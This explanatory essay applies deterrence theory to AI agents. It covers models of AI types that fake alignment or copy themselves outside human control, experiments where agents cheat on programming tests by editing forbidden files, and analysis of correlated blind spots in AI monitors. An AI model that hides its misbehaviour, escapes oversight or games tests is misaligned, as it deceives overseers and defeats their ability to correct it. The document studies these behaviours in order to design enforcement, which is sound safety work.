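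A false punishment weakens deterrence as much as a missed theft does, which Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe as an implication of the standard economic theory. So lowering *f* from 0.05 to 0.02 helps as much as raising *d* by 0.03, and may take fewer resources.

In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the two rates depend on how often enforcers examine an agent's conduct and how often their verdicts are wrong in either direction. Suppose they examine 60% of agents, clear 20% of the guilty ones they examine and condemn 5% of the innocent ones they examine. Then *d* is 0.48 and *f* is 0.03, and the difference of 0.45 is enough to deter the theft. If they examined only half the agents, the difference would be 0.375, which is too small to deter it. Examining more agents raises both *d* and *f*, but it still strengthens deterrence as long as the verdicts are better than chance.

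Mistakes also limit Becker's trade-off. The table shows what happens as the penalty rises, with *g* at 40.

| Loss from the sanction (*L*) | Detection rate needed if *f* = 0 | Detection rate needed if *f* = 0.05 | Average loss to a compliant agent if *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 200 |

Detection has to stay above the false-punishment rate however severe the penalty is, and the burden on compliant agents grows in proportion to the penalty. With a penalty of 4,000 units, a compliant agent expects to lose 200, five times what the theft would bring in. Polinsky and Shavell observe that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. An agent facing an expected loss this large would have good reason to leave, or to put its effort into avoiding judgement.

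### When a penalty is too strong

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, works out when avoiding judgement becomes the winning strategy. In their model, people decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and copy, and impose a replication penalty π on any instance they judge to be self-directed. If π is 0.3, a penalised instance that would have left 100 copies in the next cycle of training and deployment leaves 70. People misjudge an instance with probability ε, whether or not it is self-directed.

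The model has four types of AI, and each type passes its behaviour on to its copies. A type's growth factor is the average number of copies each instance leaves in the next cycle. Without costs or penalties, every instance would leave *m* copies.

- The self-directed type uses everything it earns to make more copies. People judge it correctly with probability 1 − ε, so its growth factor is *m*[1 − (1 − ε)π].
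- The compliant type spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people, and people wrongly penalise it with probability ε. Its growth factor is *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − επ).
- The display type is self-directed but spends a fraction *c*<sub>D</sub> on passing for aligned. It avoids the penalty, so its growth factor is *m*(1 − *c*<sub>D</sub>).
- The escape type spends a fraction *c*<sub>E</sub> on copying itself outside the channels people control. It also avoids the penalty, and its growth factor is *m*(1 − *c*<sub>E</sub>).

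Whichever type has the highest growth factor eventually takes over. Compliance outgrows open self-direction when (1 − *c*)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π, which rearranges to

π > *c* / (1 − 2ε + *c*ε).

This lower bound is nearly the same as the deterrence condition with errors. The detection rate is 1 − ε, the false-punishment rate is ε, the loss is π, and the gain from defecting is the cost *c* that a compliant agent bears. Substituting these into (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g* gives π > *c* / (1 − 2ε). The extra *c*ε term makes the bound slightly lower. The compliant type loses *c* as a share of its resources, so it loses fewer copies when a penalty has already reduced its numbers.

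Compliance must also outgrow display and escape. This requires (1 − *c*)(1 − επ) to exceed 1 minus the smaller of *c*<sub>D</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub>, which gives an upper bound:

π < (min{*c*<sub>D</sub>, *c*<sub>E</sub>} − *c*) / [ε(1 − *c*)].

Compliant instances still receive mistaken penalties, whereas display and escape instances have used resources to avoid penalties. A heavier penalty therefore slows the compliant type but not the other two.

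Lo and Zhao work through a case in which compliance costs 10% of resources, display costs 15%, and escape costs 20%, and people misjudge 10% of instances. The lower bound is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. They compare growth factors at three penalties, which the table gives as percentages of *m*.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
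|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91.0% | 73.0% | 19.0% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| *Fastest-growing* | *Self-directed* | *Compliant* | *Display* |

At a penalty of 0.9, open self-direction has almost stopped growing, but self-directed agents that look aligned are taking over, so enforcers might wrongly think they had succeeded. Lo and Zhao point to a similar result from 2025, in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of abandoning it.

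The upper bound depends heavily on how often people misjudge instances. With the resource figures unchanged, an error rate below about 5.6% pushes the bound above 1, so even a complete ban on copying would not be too strong. If the error rate exceeds about 27%, the bounds cross and no penalty favours compliance. Making it harder to pass for aligned also helps. If this display took 19% of resources instead of 15%, any penalty from 0.123 to nearly 1 would favour compliance. But if display took fewer resources than compliance, no penalty would favour compliance.

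Even inside the window, selection can be slow. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and self-directed instances outnumber compliant ones by 99 to 1. By these growth factors, the compliant type needs about 26 cycles to become as common as the self-directed type. Against display, its advantage is under 3% a cycle, so growing from equal numbers to a ten-to-one majority takes about 86 cycles. Lo and Zhao take a cycle to be between three months and a year, so even at the faster pace, the 86 cycles take more than 20 years.

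The same reasoning puts an upper limit on *L* for an agent that weighs its choices. Suppose it can hide the theft completely at a cost of *h* units. Hiding leaves it with *g* − *h*, and complying leaves it with −*fL*, so complying is better only if *h* > *g* + *fL*. Hiding therefore has to cost more than 45 units when *L* is 100, and more than 60 when *L* is 400. If hiding costs 50, *L* has to stay below 200. If enforcers also detect 60% of the thefts that agents don't hide, *L* has to exceed 40/0.55, or about 73. A loss of 100 is within this range, but the rare and severe penalties that look cheapest in Becker's analysis are not.

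Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts because the costs are hard to estimate. In their model, people who directly control copying impose the penalties. If aligned agents impose them instead, several of the numbers change.

A boycott that cuts an agent's earnings by 30% works like a penalty of 0.3 if those earnings pay for its copies. If the company that runs the agent pays for the copies from other funds, enforcers need the company, or whoever supplies its computing, to cooperate.

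Aligned agents might make escape harder by refusing to deal with any agent that has left the channels people control. They might also judge other agents more accurately because they have more time to watch them. But Kolt warns that monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. A display that fools one enforcer may fool every enforcer built from the same model, which would make deception easy.

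Enforcing also uses resources that an agent could have used to make copies of itself. In the worked case with a penalty of 0.3, if enforcement takes more than about 2.4% of an aligned agent's resources on top of the 10% it uses to serve people, it grows more slowly than the display type. This is true even if it enforces willingly, so someone who wants enforcers to remain common would have to replace the resources they use or decide how many copies to run on some basis other than their resources.

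## Testing whether AI agents respond to sanctions

A sanction can deter a reasoning agent only if the agent changes its conduct when the sanction becomes more likely or more severe. Researchers have begun to test this on language-model agents, in which a model trained on text reads a description of its situation and chooses each action. Some of these agents comply more when they face sanctions, some ignore them, and some comply less. The tests measured how agents react to penalties for conduct such as withholding money, buying from the wrong supplier or cheating on a programming task. None of them gave an agent a real chance to harm a person.

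### Games in which agents punish one another

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Each agent then received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens and could spend one to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Members of the other group could not reward or punish each other.

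The table sets some of the models beside people who played a similar game in 2006.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

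The Llama agents contributed as much as people but hardly ever punished anyone, so punishment can't explain much of their cooperation. The o1-mini agents, which reason at length before answering, mostly joined the group without sanctions. One wrote that nothing there enforced cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. That agent took sanctions into account only by avoiding them. Because agents picked their own group, the experiment can't show how sanctions would affect an agent that can't leave.

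Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, removed the choice and compared games with and without a punishment stage. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, using Qwen 2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. As before, each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Human players contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when they can punish, but agents of every model size contributed less, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

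One reason is that the punishment often fell on the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, so an agent that learned from its losses would have learned to contribute less. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and its punishment gave them only a weak incentive to contribute. Holding back a token saved an agent 0.6 tokens and drew about 0.25 units of extra punishment. If those units are punishment points, the agent lost 0.75 tokens, slightly more than it saved. If they are tokens, it lost only 0.25. Teo also warns that the software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so the true amounts may be higher.

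The agents may not have noticed the punishment either. Teo's sample prompts list everyone's contributions and the agent's earnings, but not punishments received. If the punishment games used the same format, an agent had to infer a penalty from its lower earnings. The models also revised their play very little. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the folk theorem suggests, but it almost never contributed less in a round it knew was the last. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and apply a fixed habit to it. An agent like that will not respond to small changes in *d* or *L*.

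Punishment had the opposite effect in a pair of runs from *Bias Cascade* (2026). Contributions fell from 46% of the maximum to zero over five rounds without punishment, but rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there when punishment was allowed, although the agents punished only at the start. This pattern is consistent with successful deterrence, since a credible threat rarely has to be carried out, but a single pair of runs could easily differ by chance.

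A better design would vary the chance of punishment and its size independently. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that allows this. Agents harvest a shared stock that regrows, as fish do. Each agent then picks another at random, may inspect it, and may punish it for taking more than the group's limit. The penalty is *L*, and how often agents inspect and punish determines *d*. If ten agents always inspect and always punish, an offender's chance of punishment is 1 − (8/9)<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.65 rather than 1, because several inspectors may pick the same agent. If each agent inspects and punishes only half the time, the chance drops to about 0.40.

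Gupta and colleagues varied the strength of punishment only among simple agents programmed to follow formulas, whose cooperation faded once punishment stopped in round 15. Their language-model agents have no numerical rule and decide whom to punish by reading a description of their peers. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from peers can together produce cooperation among these agents. That result does not show how much punishment contributes or how large the penalty has to be.

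### Fines and audits

In other experiments, a human authority imposes the sanctions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation covered suppliers' environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. That saving is *g*, not counting the uncertified suppliers' better quality and faster delivery.

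Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described an "unlikely but possible" audit with a fine of $2,400, a "possible" one with $4,800, or a "likely" one with $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues treat these as chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Under the deterrence condition, an agent should break the rule at the lowest expected fine, be indifferent at the middle one and comply at the highest.

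The wording of the rule also varied. The firm version required certified suppliers, while the neutral version only said that the state had enacted a regulation. The table gives the share of compliant purchases for five models that the small fine affected.

| Model | Firm, no fine mentioned | Firm, small fine | Neutral, no fine mentioned | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
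| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but many of these gaps are far larger. Okamoto and colleagues compare them with a study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine. On this account, a fine makes a prohibited act seem like something people can pay to do. When the rule was firm and the fine large, Gemini complied every time, as a calculating agent would.

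Another explanation is that an agent whose prompt mentions no fine may well assume that breaking a state regulation has serious consequences. Mentioning a small fine and an unlikely audit would then reveal that enforcement is weaker than the agent had assumed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to tell some agents explicitly that nobody will check and no penalty applies. If agents facing a small fine complied even less than these agents, the fine itself would be reducing compliance.

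Even Gemini did not consistently weigh the expected fine against the saving. When the prompt called certification optional but described the large fine, Gemini complied only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was more than twice the saving. Because a higher chance of an audit always came with a larger fine, these results don't show which of the two mattered.

Models can also predict that punishment will deter people without being deterred themselves. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B simulated theft, assault and prostitution in several countries, and the simulated crime rates fell as the prompts made punishment seem more severe. The model may have learned from its training text that people fear punishment, in which case the result would not show how it behaves when it stands to lose something itself.

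The most recent of these tests concerns only detection. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass all five only by violating the specification or editing a test file it had been told not to change. In half the episodes, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every change.

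| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Ozer and Nti registered their main analysis in advance for all of these models except Kimi and Gemini, which they added later. In that analysis, the notice had no statistically significant effect after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. The drops for GPT-5.6 and Kimi come from follow-up comparisons, so those results need to be repeated. The notice also named no penalty, so it left *L* unspecified.

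A clearer rule worked much better than the threat of an audit. No model cheated in 280 episodes when the prompt gave the specification priority and allowed the agent to leave the faulty test failing. Much of the cheating therefore came from how models resolved conflicting instructions, and enforcers would waste capacity by punishing agents for breaking a rule that the enforcers could have stated more clearly. These tasks provide little evidence about agents that rob people despite a clear prohibition.

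### Why the results conflict

Differences between models account for part of the disagreement. The same notice cut Kimi's cheating by more than half and had no effect on Gemini's. In Okamoto and colleagues' foundational tests, average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developer's account of its training predicted its compliance. Enforcers therefore can't assume that a mixed population of models will respond as one tested model did.

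The design of the game also affects how agents respond to sanctions. An agent that can leave a sanctioning group may never face a sanction, and one that loses tokens for contributing has no reason to contribute. Prompts also affect the response, sometimes more than the penalty does. Okamoto and colleagues found that when an employee pleaded an urgent deadline, compliance under the neutral wording and small fine fell to 9% or less in every model.

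Finally, agents can learn from punishment through the text they read or through changes to their weights. The agents in these experiments kept the same weights throughout, so a past punishment could affect them only if that text described it. When developers train an agent by trial and error, punishment can change its weights, and the effect persists after the record disappears. Tests with fixed weights may therefore understate how well punishment works during training. They are still the better guide to agents already in use, unless developers retrain those agents on what happened to them.

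### Belief in enforcement

A single case can greatly change an agent's estimate of the detection rate. Suppose the payments agent in the running example thinks enforcers catch either 20% or 60% of thefts and considers both equally likely. Its average estimate is 40%, the rate at which theft breaks even. If it hears that enforcers caught a thief, the higher rate becomes three times as likely as the lower one, its estimate rises to 50%, and it expects to lose 10 units by stealing. If it hears that a thief escaped, its estimate falls to 33% and it expects to gain about 7 units.

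Okamoto and colleagues found that news about enforcement could raise or lower compliance. After the models read that the authorities had fined another company, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance significantly in only two models, by 41 points for Nemotron and 28 for Grok. The news may also have given agents information about what other companies consider normal. Either way, publicising a real sanction takes few resources compared with investigating more cases. But an agent with information that enforcers announce only their successes should give the announcements less weight.

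An AI agent that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects to be forgiven. In Ozer and Nti's tests, the audit notice raised the share of cheating episodes in which the agent considered getting caught from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen, but neither cheated noticeably less. One Qwen agent edited the forbidden file because it expected the auditor to notice the change, see that it was necessary, and impose no penalty.

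### Harmless rules as a signal

Agents rarely see how a community treats serious offences if few agents commit them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argued that agents can learn whether a community punishes offenders at all from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Occasions to break or enforce these rules come up often, so newcomers can learn quickly. In their simulations, silly rules helped communities with enough punishers survive a loss of confidence in enforcement. In communities with too few punishers, the rules helped members discover the shortage sooner and leave.

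In the example, suppose the payments agent has never seen a theft but has seen ten agents break an invoice-formatting rule and enforcers sanction six of them. If it assumes that enforcers treat theft the same way, it considers the 60% rate about 46 times as likely as the 20% rate, and its estimate of *d* rises to 0.59.

That assumption may be wrong, because anyone can see a badly formatted invoice, but tracing a theft to the right agent takes skill and access to records. A thief that understands this difference will learn little about its own risk of punishment from how invoice rules are enforced. Enforcing harmless rules also takes up sanctioning capacity and exposes compliant agents to more mistaken punishments.

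Köster and colleagues tested a related idea in 2022, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents learned by trial and error in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous, with a delayed effect. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when there was also a taboo on a harmless berry, because the extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing. In the 2019 argument, such a rule helps by informing potential offenders instead.

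Gupta and colleagues describe a later model by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan in which agents use Bayesian inference to work out which of a list of candidate norms are in force. Among the language-model tests, the one in which Okamoto and colleagues gave agents news of a fine comes closest to the 2019 idea, but the fine was for breaking the same rule the agent was deciding whether to break. A direct test would show agents that enforcers sanction a harmless breach, then measure whether the agents steal less.

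### Compliance without a norm

Even if all the agents comply, they may not share a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough* that agents might contribute to a common pool because they imitate each other, because contributing wins them favourable treatment, or because they think they ought to. These agents behave alike until something changes. For example, imitators will stop contributing if a few others do, and agents that want favourable treatment will stop when nobody is left to give it.

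Muralidharan and colleagues had twelve agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game and privately asked each one what others typically contributed and what was socially acceptable. They tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. The agents' answers converged over time, more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. In three of the four models, agents that contributed less than they called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round, which is some evidence that their views of what was acceptable guided them.

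Asking the questions also raised contributions in every model, by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10, partly because each agent saw its own answers again in later rounds. The game had no fines, but agents rated one another, and those with poor ratings found it harder to join groups. Agents that had contributed less than their partners adjusted only slightly in response to this pressure, and several times as much in response to group discussion. The community excluded under 1% of agents outright, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents respond to a full boycott.

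### A test procedure

Someone who wants to know whether *d* and *L* will deter a particular agent can combine the better parts of these designs.

1. Give the agent a real opportunity in a sealed environment, and record what it does outside its reach. Asking how it would behave is no substitute. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of Ozer and Nti's programming episodes.

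2. State the prohibition clearly and identically throughout. Otherwise the test measures confusion about the rule.

3. Vary *d* and *L* separately, with numbers the agent can see. The table shows how much the payments agent gains or loses on average by stealing 40 units, compared with complying.

| Detection rate | Loss of 50 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +30 | +20 | −40 |
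| 0.5 | +15 | −10 | −160 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −40 | −280 |

An agent that follows the deterrence condition steals where the figure is positive and complies where it is negative. The two cells at −40 have the same expected penalty, so if the agent steals more often in the one with rare detection and a heavy loss, certainty deters it more than severity does. Experimenters can repeat the grid with losses of money, tools and progress on the agent's task, since it may care about only one of these.

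4. Include two controls without sanctions. In one, say nothing about enforcement. In the other, say that nobody will check and no penalty applies. The first shows what the agent assumes and the second shows what it does without a threat.

5. Carry out the sanctions over repeated rounds. Let some agents keep a record of their punishments and erase it for others. If only the first group improves, the agents are learning from the record, and enforcers must make sure that it survives.

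6. Check conduct when the agent thinks it is unobserved. Place some opportunities where the ordinary logs appear not to reach, while a hidden log continues to record. An announcement that nobody is watching may look like a test, so use several kinds of cue. Ozer and Nti's human and AI judges could not reliably tell from an agent's answers whether it suspected an evaluation. A large gap between watched and unwatched conduct means that the detection rate in unwatched situations has to meet the threshold by itself.

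7. Measure expectations in separate runs, because asking about them can change conduct. Repeat the main comparisons under an urgent deadline too.

8. Run enough trials for the size of the population. The two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes. Even if those episodes were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 thefts if each of 10,000 agents had one opportunity. To put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a single theft.

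Enforcers should use the results to decide where to focus their resources. An agent that complies even when it believes nobody will check needs little deterrence, though enforcers should retest each new version. If an agent responds to *d* but hardly to *L*, they should improve monitoring before increasing penalties. If an agent steals at every combination of *d* and *L* in the grid, better monitoring or heavier sanctions within that range won't deter it, so enforcers would have to limit what it can reach or stop others from copying it.

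## Setting the rate of detection

To deter the theft in the running example, enforcers have to catch and sanction more than 40% of such thefts. A theft counts toward that figure only if several steps succeed. The rate also depends on whether the monitors miss the same thefts, and whether anyone keeps the monitors running once thefts become rare.

### The parts of the detection rate

A monitor is a person or program that examines what agents do. Monitors first have to observe the act. They then have to recognise it as a breach, and trace it to the right agent while a sanction can still reach that agent. The detection rate is the product of the success rates at these steps:

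*d* = share observed × share of those recognised × share of those attributed in time.

Suppose monitors observe 90% of thefts, recognise 80% of those they observe, and attribute 60% of those they recognise in time. Then *d* is 0.432, which is barely enough. Observing every theft would raise *d* only to 0.48, while attributing every recognised theft in time would raise it to 0.72. If monitors attributed only 40% of recognised thefts in time, *d* could not exceed 0.40, even if enforcers added more cameras and logs.

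Some breaches go undetected because they leave no trace in any single record. Suppose the payments agent gives slightly worse exchange rates to clients who never check. Each payment looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the same payment for two clients. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested language-model monitors on a similar problem, detecting leaks of one customer's data to another. On the clearest leaks, a 20-line program was always right, while nine monitors averaged 61%. Monitors asked to imagine a second run for comparison did no better than chance, but applying the same rule to an actual second run gave 90%. So enforcers sometimes need to rerun an agent under changed conditions, because even a better monitor couldn't find the breach from the logs alone.

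In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors most easily spotted violations of safety rules and permissions, and often missed reasoning distorted by bias or sycophancy. An agent that moves money without permission is therefore probably easier to catch than one that talks its client into a bad investment. Enforcers need a separate estimate of *d* for each kind of breach, because an agent can choose the kind they overlook.

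Where several agents share an account, giving each its own credentials can make it easier to tell which agent took an action, without extra monitoring. It also saves time in identifying a defector, which matters because a defector may need very little time to pass its gains to another agent.

### Combining monitors

Suppose each monitor catches a share *q* of breaches, counting only those it observes, recognises and attributes in time. If the monitors' misses are independent, a breach escapes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so together they catch

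1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Five monitors that each catch 10% therefore catch 41% together, which is just enough for the example. The example would require a sixth if each monitor also falsely accused 1% of compliant agents. Catching 90% would take 22 monitors.

The formula assumes that enforcers act on a single alarm. If they waited for three of the five monitors to agree, they would catch fewer than 1% of thefts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how many correct answers a majority vote can discard. At least one of the fifteen models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Someone still has to find out which model is right, so a single alarm should open an investigation rather than trigger a sanction.

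Independence is the weak point of this arithmetic. Suppose a share *s* of breaches is invisible to every monitor and each monitor catches a share *q* of the rest. Together they catch

(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

In each row of the table, a single monitor catches 10% of all breaches, so testing monitors one at a time would not distinguish the three cases.

| Invisible to all monitors | Each monitor catches, of the rest | Caught by 5 | Caught by 8 | Caught by 20 | Monitors needed to exceed 40% |
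|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41.0% | 57.0% | 87.8% | 5 |
| 50% | 20% | 33.6% | 41.6% | 49.4% | 8 |
| 60% | 25% | 30.5% | 36.0% | 39.9% | No number is enough |

These average detection rates deter only an agent that can't tell which breaches would go undetected. Enforcers have to close any blind spot that agents can find, however high the average is.

### Why monitors miss the same breaches

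Two monitors built on the same model have learned from the same data and tend to fail on the same cases. Using different models helps only partly, because their errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and job applications. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models, even from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

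Later studies put a number on the loss. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families labelled how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many such judges one adds, the figure can't pass 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges checking product data, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

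The most recent of these studies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judged which of two answers was better and was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Ten judgements from smaller, less accurate open-weight models correlated at only 0.21. Neither a shared model family nor a shared style of prompt consistently explained the overlap. Even when two copies of one model differed only in their random training seed, their errors still correlated at 0.36 to 0.39.

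These effective numbers can't simply replace *n* in the formula for combined monitors, because they describe how much a panel's average vote tells us, whereas a thief escapes only if every monitor misses. Kohli also reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. That is a shared blind spot of about 5%, far smaller than the 50% in the table. But nobody had chosen those items to fool the judges, and a thief would look for acts that the monitors miss.

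If two monitors each catch a share *q* of thefts and their misses correlate at ρ, both miss with probability (1 − *q*)² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). Two monitors that each catch 30% of thefts would together catch 51% if they missed independently. With a correlation of 0.56, they catch only 39%, which is too few to make theft unprofitable. Replacing one of them with a weaker model that catches just 20% would raise the pair's share to 43% if its misses correlated with the other's at 0.07, the average Hossain and colleagues found between frontier and open-weight judges. This assumes that misses among monitors correlate about as strongly as errors among judges, which enforcers would have to check.

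*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that in 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors, both monitors missed the same harmful request more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining monitors barely improved detection when the false-alarm rate was held equal.

A monitor may also be lenient toward an agent that resembles it. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that monitors failed to report risky actions more often when an action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier step than when a user presented it. Telling a monitor that the action came from the same model did not by itself have this effect. An agent should therefore not check its own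 work within the same conversation, and a monitor built on the same model should at least read the record in a new one.

People may make useful monitors for the same reason that weaker models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. The human figure compares people with one another rather than with models, so it doesn't prove that human and machine errors differ. Still, a person whose savings have disappeared will often notice without interpreting a log. Simple programs that reconcile accounts also fail differently from language models.

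Enforcers can't measure a shared blind spot from their records, which omit the thefts that every monitor missed, but they can estimate it by staging thefts. If testers stage 200 harmless thefts of many kinds and 60 get past every monitor, the blind spot, *s*, is at most about 30% for those kinds of theft. Running the monitors again on the 60 shows how many they missed by chance. The testers should include people who try hard to avoid detection, since testing only ordinary thefts would underestimate *s*.

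### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats *d* as fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it overlooks the other people involved, who change how closely they watch in response to what offenders do. He illustrated this with an inspection game in which monitoring takes resources and each side responds to the other.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out a standard version of the game. An offender gains *g* but also loses a penalty, written here as *L*, if an inspector is watching. An inspection costs the inspector *k*, and catching an offender earns a reward *r*, which is larger than *k*. People gain by offending when nobody inspects, which gives inspectors a reason to inspect. But once inspections stop the offending, inspectors have no offenders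 to catch and do better by not inspecting.

The only equilibrium leaves each side indifferent. Offenders are indifferent when the inspection rate is *g*/*L*, the threshold in the deterrence condition. Inspectors are indifferent when the expected reward just covers the cost, so the violation rate settles at

*k*/*r*.

This can't be zero unless inspections are free. Suppose an inspection costs 2 units and a catch earns 20. The first row of the table gives the equilibrium for the example theft, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

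| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 40, *L* = 100, *k* = 2, *r* = 20 | 40% | 10% |
| The penalty rises to 400 | 10% | 10% |
| The cost of an inspection falls to 1 | 40% | 5% |
| An inspection catches only half of violations | 80% | 20% |

A penalty four times as heavy doesn't reduce theft, because inspectors respond by inspecting less often, until theft is as attractive as before. Cheaper inspections do reduce theft, even though inspectors end up inspecting no more often. The last row assumes, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) does, that an inspection catches a violator only with some probability. If that probability were below 40%, even constant inspection would not deter the theft.

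Ishikawa and Fontanari then let both sides learn by imitating whoever does better. In very large populations, theft and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and the penalty matters again. Crime is most likely to die out when penalties are very heavy or only slightly larger than the gain, and most likely to take over at penalties in between.

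Their result for very scarce inspectors is more worrying. If crime starts out below *k*/*r*, inspecting brings a net loss, so the inspectors stop and the whole population becomes criminal. Crime dies out only if it starts above that level, because inspecting is then worthwhile. The result depends on agents learning only by imitation, so once nobody inspects, there is no inspector left to copy. But it describes a real temptation to cut monitoring when a population of agents looks honest.

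Aligned agents can avoid this problem if, as assumed here, they bear the cost of enforcing without needing a reward for each catch. They commit to inspecting slightly more than 40% of opportunities, even when they find nothing. A reasoning agent then can't expect to profit from theft. The inspections cost about 0.8 units per opportunity, or 8,000 units for every 10,000 opportunities, and their only visible result is an absence of thefts. Whoever funds the enforcers should set the budget from *g*/*L*, because a budget tied to the number of recent catches recreates the inspection game.

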